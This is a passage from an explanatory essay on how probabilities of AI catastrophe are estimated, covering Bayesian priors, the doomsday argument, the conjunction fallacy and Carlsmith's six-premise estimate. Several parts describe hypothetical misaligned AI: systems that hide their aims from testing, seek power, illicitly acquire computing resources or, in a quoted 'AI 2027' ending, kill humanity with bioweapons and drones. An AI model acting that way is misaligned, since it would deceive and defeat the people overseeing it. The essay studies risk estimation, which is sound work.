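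They particularly recommend structured elicitation for AI. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer a set of questions, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Persistent interviewing can also help. In an unpublished study, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, and many refused to accept that it could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then had them think through what properties such a disease would need. By the end he had useful answers that agreed reasonably well. One specialist still thought it impossible, but now gave a reason that others could examine, which was that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

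Beard and colleagues also want researchers to state how confident they are in each estimate, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The panel uses one set of terms for how probable something is and another for how good the evidence is. A p(doom) in this style might read "10%, with very low confidence". They think researchers avoid such statements because admitting uncertainty makes an estimate look less credible, and because setting out the reasoning makes mistakes easier to find. They consider neither a good excuse. They also ask researchers to stop repeating poor estimates just because they have been published, when better ones exist.

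In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum (2020) replied that decision-makers often care less about the number than about the analysis behind it and what they can learn from it. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted his point that more rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, but thought the field could easily improve both rigor and ease of use. If Baum is right about decision-makers, a carefully reasoned estimate of the risk from AI could help even those who reject its final figure, because they could see which step they disagree with.

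## Starting probabilities that the evidence cannot correct

When the evidence is weak, a person's final probability depends largely on their starting one. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming would not change their probability at all. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe this century a probability of 0.01% and another gives it 20%. Both then learn something that they agree is five times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first person's probability rises to about 0.05% and the second's to about 56%.

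The second person's odds (1 to 4) were about 2,500 times the first person's (1 to 9,999) before the evidence arrived, and they still are afterwards, because a likelihood ratio that both people accept multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. Enough independent evidence would still bring both people close to certainty, though it would take about ten pieces of this strength. Bayesians call this washing out the prior, and it is their usual answer to the complaint that priors are arbitrary.

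The answer holds only if nobody starts at exactly 0% or 100%, because no likelihood ratio moves those credences. The evidence also has to be more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, and people have to agree at least roughly on which hypothesis it favors. If the first person thinks the same news is five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, that person drops from 0.01% to 0.002% while the second rises from 20% to 56%. The ratio between their odds then grows from 2,500 to about 62,500.

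### Models that fit the same history equally well

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence about AI rarely meets these conditions. The essayist accepts Bayesian reasoning and generally favors putting numbers on uncertainty, but objects to probabilities that are not "canonical". A probability is canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at about the same value from the same evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and would pull any reasonable estimate toward the same narrow range.

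The essayist's example of frameworks that don't converge is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway if nobody does anything. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which the AI is an incoming asteroid and the people who hope it will bring them eternal life reason like a cult. Both frameworks would lead people to expect another year in which the world does not end, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and each side's posterior stays close to its prior. The essayist concedes that the example is imperfect, because Bostrom does not defend a particular p(doom) and runs his calculations for values from 1% to 99%.

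An average over many models depends on how much weight each model gets, so it may be less stable than a Bayesian might expect, even if it includes moderate models. One formal approach gives simpler hypotheses more prior weight. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis, and each extra bit halves the weight. The length depends on the programming language, and the essayist suggests that a disaster which is simple to describe in one camp's concepts may need a long translation into the other's. Ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one family of models gives a 50% probability of doom and another gives 1%. Someone who favors the first family by 1,000 to 1 gets an average of just under 50%, and someone who favors the second by as much gets just over 1%. The translation has a finite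 length, which limits the disagreement, and the essayist does not claim that any number is as good as any other.

New evidence can also widen the disagreement between the camps. If an AI company released a model that found many previously unknown security flaws in software, people in Yudkowsky's camp might conclude that AI was advancing faster than humans could control it, and raise their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People in the other camp might lower theirs because they expected the scare to make governments act in time.

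A reader objected in the essay's comments that aliens on a planet no meteor had ever hit could still use physics to work out that an approaching moon-sized meteor would probably kill them. The reader thought AI was similar, because arguments about doom are really about models that can be tested against the world's plentiful evidence on algorithms, economics and politics. On this view, an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could settle the question from what is already known. The essayist agreed about the meteor but answered that everyone there accepts the same physics, whereas people disagree about what mechanism would produce an AI catastrophe. Even a large amount of evidence doesn't help people choose between two models if both predict all of it.

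That answer assumes what the reader disputed. The evidence does leave the prior unchanged if two models give the same probability to everything observed so far, but the serious models of AI risk may not do so. If training tends to produce deceptive systems, we should be more likely to find deception in today's weaker systems than if training produces obedient ones. The likelihood ratio for such a finding might be only 2 or 3, but it is unlikely to be exactly 1.

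Years without a catastrophe also provide evidence, though it can build up slowly. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year under one model and practically no chance under another. Ten quiet years have a probability of about 90% under the first model and 100% under the second, so they would lower a 20% credence in the first model to about 18%. A thousand quiet years would have a probability of about 1 in 23,000 under the first model, and hardly anyone would still believe it. The essayist's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors in place is true only of models that put all the danger beyond some threshold that nobody has crossed. In Alexander's scenario, for example, the danger comes from the first AIs that humans can no longer stop, so safe years before that point reveal little about what happens after it.

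The essayist also argues that broad definitions of catastrophe make the probability depend on who computes it. If the event is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of simulated history can show that it has happened, because humanity might still recover. Two people who turn this definition into a test may therefore count different futures as catastrophes. This affects Ord's definition much more than Hubinger's estimate, because a simulation could show whether AI had killed every human within ten years.

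The essay's remedy is for rival camps to name in advance an observable event that would have to precede the catastrophe. One suggested event is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human direction. If the camps also agreed beforehand whether the event would raise or lower their estimates, its occurrence or continued absence could start to reduce the influence of their starting probabilities.

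### Priors from different reference classes

If current evidence barely changes the prior, the prediction depends heavily on how people choose that prior. People who think AI has a reference class still have several to choose from. In some of them the event has never happened, and using the observed frequency of zero as the prior would imply that it can't happen. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by initially assuming that every possible frequency is equally likely. After n cases without the event, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next one.

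Biologists have long used a benchmark of one extinction per million species per year. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues consider this too high in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (2015). They also mention the familiar claim that human activity has raised extinction rates to between 100 and 1,000 times the background level. The table applies these rates to a single species over a century. The counts of technologies and prophecies are invented.

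| Reference class | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 9,998 new technologies, none of which ended the world | 0.01% for the next technology |
| Three exceptionally powerful technologies, none of which ended the world | 20% for the next such technology |
| Species at the old background benchmark | 0.01% per century |
| Species at 100 to 1,000 times that benchmark | About 1% to 10% per century |
| 200 failed prophecies of the end of the world | 0.5% for the next prophecy |

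Two people could arrive at the 0.01% and 20% in the opening example by counting technologies, differing only about which inventions resemble advanced AI. Counting species gives a similar range. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool would use the ordinary background extinction rate, while someone who sees it as the arrival of a more capable species might look at animal extinctions after humans spread. In both cases, most of the disagreement about AI is already present in the choice of reference class.

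People have announced the end of the world many times, and every date that has passed was wrong. This record is better evidence about the prophets than about the dangers, even though it looks like the most embarrassing reference class for anyone who predicts disaster. If people announce the end about as often when there is no danger as when there is, an announcement has a likelihood ratio near 1, so a listener should keep the credence they had before hearing it rather than lower it. A skeptic can fairly use the record to show that alarm alone is weak evidence. But a warning based on a revelation may not belong in the same class as one based on a mechanism other people can examine. For prophecies of human extinction, the record could also contain only failures, because nobody would have survived to record a success.

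### What people can learn from having survived

Humanity's records can never include its own extinction, however high the risk has been. Philosophers use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe, and several have argued that it biases risk estimates based on the past. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it does not. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* how large such a bias could be for natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes.

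Snyder-Beattie and colleagues first set the bias aside. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The probability of lasting that long is about 10% with a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 (about 0.1% a century), and about one in a million with a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 (about 0.7% a century). They conclude that the natural risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000. If they count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

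They then allow for the fact that somebody has to be alive to do the calculation. Suppose that early humans needed a further development, such as language or science, before they could study their own past, and that this normally takes a very long time. If the extinction rate were high, most human lineages would die out first, and the few that survived to that stage would have reached it unusually early and so have a short past. With an average of one extinction every 1,000 years, a typical observer would look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans look back on at least 200,000. In the simplest model, allowing for this bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

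The reasoning fails if science always takes about 195,000 years to develop, because every observer would then have a long past however high the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests the timing was not fixed. They also checked their limits against events that humans did not need to survive. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

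Evidence can overwhelm a strong prior. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the natural risk of human extinction is 1 in 10,000 a year, and gives the remaining 1% to a negligible risk. If they took humanity's 200,000-year record of survival at face value, their confidence in the higher risk would fall to about 1 in 5 million.

The same method reveals very little about new technology, because the limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or declined. If a danger had appeared 80 years ago and carried a 1% chance of extinction each year, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving until today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but admit that this judgment is far more speculative. They cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three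 and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. Kennedy's estimate and the 0.1% figure are both guesses of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument also uses the human past, but its conclusion is much more alarming. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, credits the physicist Brandon Carter with thinking of it first, though Carter did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the physicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

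Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. *Doomsday Argument*, a reference page on LessWrong, cites an estimate of about 108 billion births so far, so a person alive today has a birth rank of roughly 100 billion. The chance that a randomly chosen human holds any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the smaller total is 1,000.

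Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1% probability had odds of 1 to 99. The new odds are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Only someone who started below 0.1% would still think the smaller total less likely. The only evidence used in the calculation is roughly how many people came before, which the person knew all along. It includes no information about weapons, disease or AI.

The 91% has no date attached, so it is not quite a p(doom). In one of Bostrom's scenarios, 12 billion people each live about 80 years, which means 150 million births a year. At that rate, the remaining 100 billion births would take about 670 years. They could take far longer if the population shrank, and humans might evolve into successors who no longer counted as human. Leslie presented the argument as a reason for people to raise whatever estimate they already had, and he hoped it would make them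 more careful.

Gott's version does not use a prior. If people observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its life. Its future will then last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, reports that this gives a species 200,000 years old between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The lower end matches the 5,100-year estimate that Beard and colleagues found in the literature. Gott also applied his rule to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969 and came down within the predicted range. But Bostrom points out that a terrorist with a truck full of explosives parked near Stonehenge should not predict Stonehenge's future from its age. Gott's rule likewise ignores what people know about humanity's prospects. Carter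 and Leslie's version uses that knowledge in the prior, so it is the better test of Bayesian reasoning.

### Whether anyone is a random human

The likelihood ratio of 1,000 depends on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were random samples from all the observers in their reference class. He illustrates it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. A man picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball and gets number 7. He should now be 99.999% sure that he has the small urn. Nobody disputes this, because he drew the ball at random. The self-sampling assumption applies the same reasoning to today's people, although nobody drew them from a pool that included everyone who will ever be born.

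*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) answers that the assumption does not need a real lottery. A contestant on a game show can give each of three doors a one-third chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone placed it at random. The comparison is imperfect, because the contestant does not know at first where the prize is, while nobody has ever had to wonder whether they live near the beginning of human history or trillions of births later. Bostrom thinks that defenders of the argument could force a skeptic to accept it only by describing a situation in which the skeptic knew everything relevant about the risks but not their own birth rank. He tried to construct one in which humans share the universe with a million similar species, but he found that the skeptic would still know their rank among humans.

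Neal drops the sampling step in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In his method, people use everything they know about themselves, but only as evidence that someone with exactly those memories exists. The total number of humans then matters only in that it must be large enough to include a person of that rank. Both 200 billion and 200 trillion are large enough, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a 1% credence stays at 1%.

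Neal supports this with a reversed case. If the last human alive reasoned like Carter and Leslie, they would conclude that surprisingly few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference but think it would have little effect, because the last human would know a great deal about the past, and what they call a relatively modest factor would do little to change a strong prior. People today know far less about the size of the future population, and a ratio of 1,000 greatly changes a starting probability of 1%.

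### Which observers to count

People who accept random sampling must still specify the group being sampled. *Homo sapiens* is the obvious choice, but *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) lists mammals and philosophers as alternatives and calls the choice arbitrary or ill-defined. Neal estimates that reasonable changes to the group could shift the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. He also asks whether descendants with computers in their brains would still belong to it. If they would not, the argument might imply only that people will start using implants, and humanity could then colonize the galaxy.

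The argument's defenders reply that choosing a different class means asking a different question. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) compares birth ranks with latitudes. A person can pick any of several groups they belong to, count how many of its members were born farther south, and use that rank to estimate the group's size. Leslie also thought people could choose whichever class they wanted to know about, provided they adjusted their priors to match.

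Bostrom shows why adjusting the prior is not enough. Suppose someone is sure that people who know the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and gives this a 25% chance of happening before 2100. The argument gives one posterior when applied to all humans and another when applied only to those who know the structure of DNA, although both are supposed to be the probability of the same event. The prior is 25% in both cases, so there is nothing to adjust.

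Brewer and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that the class must be at least as large as the group the question is about. This rules out using people who know about DNA to answer a question about all humans. Above that size, they argue, the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions. In their example, Alice can count herself among *Homo sapiens* or among all members of the genus *Homo*. Using the larger class multiplies the likelihood by the share of the genus that belongs to her species, which becomes one more unknown to estimate. They give intuitive arguments for this and leave a formal theory for later work.

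The result seems to depend on what people believe about that share. Suppose the class also includes 200 trillion intelligent aliens, and that their number is unrelated to how long humans last. The chance of being one particular observer is then 1 in 200.2 trillion if the human total is small and 1 in 400 trillion if it is large. The likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 2, and the 1% credence rises to only 2%. If the human share of all observers is the same whatever the human total, the ratio goes back to 1,000. So an estimate of whether humans will survive can depend on beliefs about aliens they will never have contact with. Olum regards this as a reason to distrust the whole argument.

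### The self-indication assumption

Olum's main objection is that the argument leaves out a piece of evidence, the person's own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, this evidence favors hypotheses on which more people exist, because they provide more chances to exist. In the example, existence is 1,000 times as likely if the total is 200 trillion. The odds of the smaller total start at 1 to 99, and this reduces them to 1 to 99,000. The birth rank then multiplies them by 1,000, which brings them back to 1 to 99. The two factors cancel for any pair of totals, so the person in the example is left with the ordinary estimate of 1%.

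Olum defends the assumption with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of these people wakes up and learns that their room is among the first ten. With self-sampling alone, that person starts at 50% for heads and moves to 99%, because only 1% of the people created after tails would be in those rooms. With self-indication as well, the person starts at 99% for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and learning the room number brings the probability back to 50%.

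Olum compares this with two experiments that use a large pool of volunteers. If the experimenter fills the rooms by choosing volunteers at random, being chosen is evidence for tails, and a chosen person who learns that their room is one of the first ten should give heads a probability of 50%. If the experimenter promised one volunteer a place however the coin landed, that volunteer should give heads 99% after learning the same thing. Olum thinks real life is more like the random choice, because nobody was guaranteed to exist.

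He also uses a case adapted from Bostrom to show what self-sampling would permit without the assumption. A nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage but leave survivors. People make a firm plan to colonize space if it explodes, so that a thousand times as many humans will eventually live. By the logic of the doomsday argument, the explosion would make today's people improbably early among all humans, so its odds fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of less than 1%, even though the plan has no effect on the star. Olum considers this ridiculous, especially because the same reasoning works if the star has already exploded and the light has not yet arrived.

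The self-indication assumption has an equally strange consequence. It would make a "presumptuous philosopher" confident that the universe has an enormous population, merely because a larger population offers more chances to exist. Brewer and colleagues show that Neal's method has the same problem. With a common choice of priors, a woman who had spent her whole life in a jail cell could become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reject Olum's defense of the assumption but say that people can consistently reject the doomsday argument too. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also concludes that several arguments for self-indication are flawed or inconclusive, so anyone who wants to reject the doomsday argument needs a different objection to it.

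### Bayes' rule and its inputs

Carter and Leslie's supporters get 91% and Olum gets 1% from the same prior and the same birth rank. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. They disagree about how probable a person's existence and birth rank are under each total, and the rule cannot settle that because it takes those probabilities as given. In the dispute over AI, people also disagree about the prior and often about what new evidence means. The fault in a bad forecast therefore lies in these inputs. Critics can fairly object that a posterior looks equally precise whether its inputs came from fossils or from an assumption about random sampling, so a reader needs to see the prior and the likelihood ratio separately.

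The doomsday argument also shows how hard it is to keep a doubtful input from affecting the answer. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of Bostrom's book, mentions more than a hundred objections he has encountered, many of which contradict each other. Most people are more confident that the argument fails than they are about why. This is sensible, because an incredible conclusion is some evidence against the premises. But suppose someone gives self-sampling alone a 10% chance of being the right way to reason, and otherwise keeps the original estimate of 1%. Their combined credence is 0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 10%. This is ten times their original estimate, even though they almost entirely reject the argument.

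## Long chains of assumptions and many routes to disaster

The doomsday argument depends mainly on one doubtful assumption, about sampling. Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe usually depend on several assumptions, and critics have long complained about stringing them together. In a 2023 dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker wrote that people who fear extinction by AI begin with a couple of assumptions and keep adding "one dubious assumption after another" until they are far beyond experience and plausibility. In his view, each added assumption multiplies the ignorance, and people who reason this way ignore the countless practical obstacles that nobody can anticipate.

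But the more doubtful steps a catastrophe requires, the lower its forecast probability should be. If it requires five steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Pinker's complaint therefore supports a charge of overconfidence only against people who don't multiply the probabilities, or who set them too high.

Pinker and Alexander argued about AI in public in the autumn of 2026, after Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he sees debates as a spectator sport, and repeated his view that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. His first example was the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent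 system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. Each generation of language models has been more capable than the last, and he sees no good reason to expect progress to stop just before it reaches human level. As evidence that a model's different skills improve together, he cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which one factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. He also said that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models would get much smarter. In the 2022 discussion, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that the models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another, a question GPT-4 could answer.

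This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to stop improving soon, but it supports only an early step in the argument for catastrophe. Highly capable systems would still have to pursue goals that people don't share, get past attempts to correct them and gain enough power to do permanent harm. Rising test scores are weak evidence about any of these later steps. Pinker's failed predictions count against his judgment about AI progress, but they don't show that the people who predict disaster have better judgment.

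### Why a detailed story can feel likelier than it is

Pinker began his next reply, in November, with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander and several others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which infect almost everyone without being noticed. A chemical spray then triggers them, and drones kill the few survivors.

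A story this specific is almost certainly wrong in its details, whatever the size of the risk. Adding detail can never make a prediction more probable, because every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. Yet people often judge the longer version more likely, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. Mind Matters (2025) quotes their best-known example, from 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Between 85% and 90% chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

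Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the answer reasonable. But Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* cites tests in which each person saw only one of the descriptions and couldn't compare it with another. People still tended to rate the longer description as more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same thing among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations, gave a higher probability. But if an invasion was a plausible cause of a break and hardly anyone had thought of it, reading about Poland gave the second group a good reason to raise their estimate of a break. The first group's estimate would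 then have been too low, because they had overlooked a route to a break.

A scenario like "AI 2027" can therefore mislead readers by making one route to disaster vivid, or inform them by describing a route they had missed. Yudkowsky himself warns about the first effect in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favorite futurist attaches to each prediction.

Critics can make the reverse mistake and reject a broad claim because one story about it is implausible. Suppose someone gives extinction by AI a credence of 20%. If it happens, they think, there is a one in ten chance that it happens in 2030. If it happens then, there is a one in three chance that biological weapons are the cause, and if they are, a one in ten chance that a chemical spray sets them off. Their credence in the whole story is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1/3 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,500. They can consider the story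 absurd and keep the 20%. Pinker sets the "AI 2027" ending beside Alexander's estimates of one in five and one in three, but those estimates don't depend on the spray, the drones or the year. Pinker adds that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away, although the killing in the passage he quotes comes in 2030.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Few people who publish a p(doom) write out their steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. He gives a credence to each of six premises about the period before 2070, assuming each time that the earlier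 premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
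| The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. He goes no higher than 40% on the third premise partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems, unless they deliberately hide their aims. He considers such deception possible but a fairly specific kind of behavior. For the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the defeat of humanity, but he thinks a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

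Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he entered his most optimistic and most pessimistic credences, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His 5% estimate is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought such possibilities might justify adding a percentage point or two.

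In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%. His note about the change gives only the new total, but small increases in the individual credences would be enough to double his earlier estimate. If the two credences of 65% rose to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the two of 40% to 46%, the product would be about 10.4%. A reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether he had changed his mind about something important or had become slightly more worried about most of the premises.

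Carlsmith warns that the final estimate may depend too much on how many premises a person lists. People are generally reluctant to call anything very probable, so each extra premise tends to lower the estimate. A critic might accept his list but add that the systems must be able to copy themselves, hide from their operators, obtain money and avoid being stopped by rival AIs. Even if the critic gives each of these four conditions a 90% probability, multiplying by 0.9⁴ cuts the estimate by about a third, from 5.1% to about 3.4%.

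That reduction is justified only if the four conditions raise doubts that Carlsmith's estimates didn't already include. If he was already thinking about rival AIs when he gave the fifth premise 40%, the critic has counted the same doubt twice. When someone splits a premise into parts, the credences for the parts should multiply back to the original figure. Two equally likely parts of a 40% premise would each need about 63%. Giving each part 50% instead cuts the premise to 25% without any new reason for doubt.

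Carlsmith tried the opposite exercise and compressed his argument into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. This check is weaker than it looks, because he was trying to be consistent with his earlier answer and was used to thinking in six steps. He also points out that a short list can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. A more informative test would give the short list to one group of people and the long list to another, and compare their answers.

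### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky rejects this style of estimate altogether and calls the mistake behind it the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* describes his main example in detail. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best an even chance at each. Six even chances in a row come to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

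By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. Yudkowsky concedes that 2% may have been a reasonable estimate in August, since Trump surprised many people. He thinks Silver's error was to estimate the last two stages without considering what passing the first four would show about Trump. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than expected, so his estimated chance of passing the fifth should go up. Silver knew about conditional probability, but people tend to revise their opinions much less when they imagine an early success than when they see it happen.

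Yudkowsky also thinks that people drift toward middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look improbable. And some stages turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place.

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way seems too strong. If an event really requires A, B and C, its probability is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and this is as certain as Bayes' rule. Someone whose overall credence differs from that product has contradicted themselves. People also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply when they should. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point about conditional probability may help explain why.

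A thief has to open ten locks and has a 90% chance with each. If the locks are independent, the thief opens all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), which is less than most people would guess. But suppose that nine thieves in ten can open any lock of this kind, and the tenth can't open any. A randomly chosen thief still has a 90% chance with each lock, but now also has a 90% chance of opening all ten. Multiplying would give the wrong answer here, because a thief who opens the first lock can open the rest.

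The same arithmetic can make a catastrophe look likely. Suppose humanity will survive advanced AI only if ten things go right, such as developers testing their systems honestly, governments acting on warnings, and nobody stealing the most dangerous models. If each condition has a 90% chance and they are independent, humanity has a 35% chance of survival, and p(doom) is 65%. If all ten depend on a single fact, such as whether governments take the danger seriously, p(doom) could be 10%.

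Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a version of this with years instead of conditions. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might feel that a 99% chance of survival was sensible for that year. Applying that figure to every year gives a 63% chance of extinction within the century. Harms means this as a parody. The result is worthless because a 99.9% chance of survival each year would lower the chance of extinction to about 10%, and nobody's intuition about 2093 is precise enough to tell 99% from 99.9%.

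When success at one step makes success at the next more likely, multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent gives a result that is too low. This mistake made Trump's nomination look too improbable in Silver's forecast, and it can make p(doom) too low when the steps lead to catastrophe. When the steps are conditions for survival, it makes the estimated chance of survival too low and p(doom) too high.

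### Forecasts of near-certain doom

The highest estimates come from people who think disaster needs very few steps. Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) Shendruk listed as over 95%, set out his case with Nate Soares in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional claim about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans. Harms, who agrees with the book, stresses that the likelihood of anyone building such a system is a separate question, and that the book argues for stopping until better methods exist. A reader who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of being built, and a 95% chance of causing extinction if it was, would have a p(doom) of 47.5%.

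Yudkowsky and Soares call their prediction "an easy call". An outcome can be easy to predict even when the way it comes about is not. Nobody knows which moves a grandmaster will use to beat a beginner, but the grandmaster will almost certainly win, and it would be a mistake to estimate the beginner's chances by multiplying the probabilities of the moves in one particular game. If a superintelligent AI wanted something incompatible with human survival, it would probably have many ways to get it, so the failure of any one plan would not make people much safer. The comparison assumes that such an AI will exist and will act against humanity. Predictions about chess can also draw on the records of countless games, while there are no such records for superintelligent AI.

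Shared steps therefore limit how much a large number of routes can add. Carlsmith's credences imply a 20.8% chance that his first three premises are all true. A thousand routes that depend on those premises could contribute no more than 20.8% in total, even if disaster were certain once the premises held. The conditional form of the book's claim also explains little of the difference. Assuming that people can build the systems Carlsmith describes and have strong incentives to do so raises his estimate from about 5% to about 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing more powerful systems than his, so the two estimates don't cover the same case. But most of the disagreement must be about what happens after people can build dangerous AI.

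Some of the book's critics are frightened of AI themselves. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave AI misalignment a 2.6% chance of killing or disempowering everyone. He called that risk insane, and urged readers to look for jobs in alignment research. Harms quotes his estimate, which has five ways for things to go well:

| How catastrophe might be avoided | Chance that it works, if the ones above fail | Chance of catastrophe so far |
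|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces AI that is safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses alarm people, who shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

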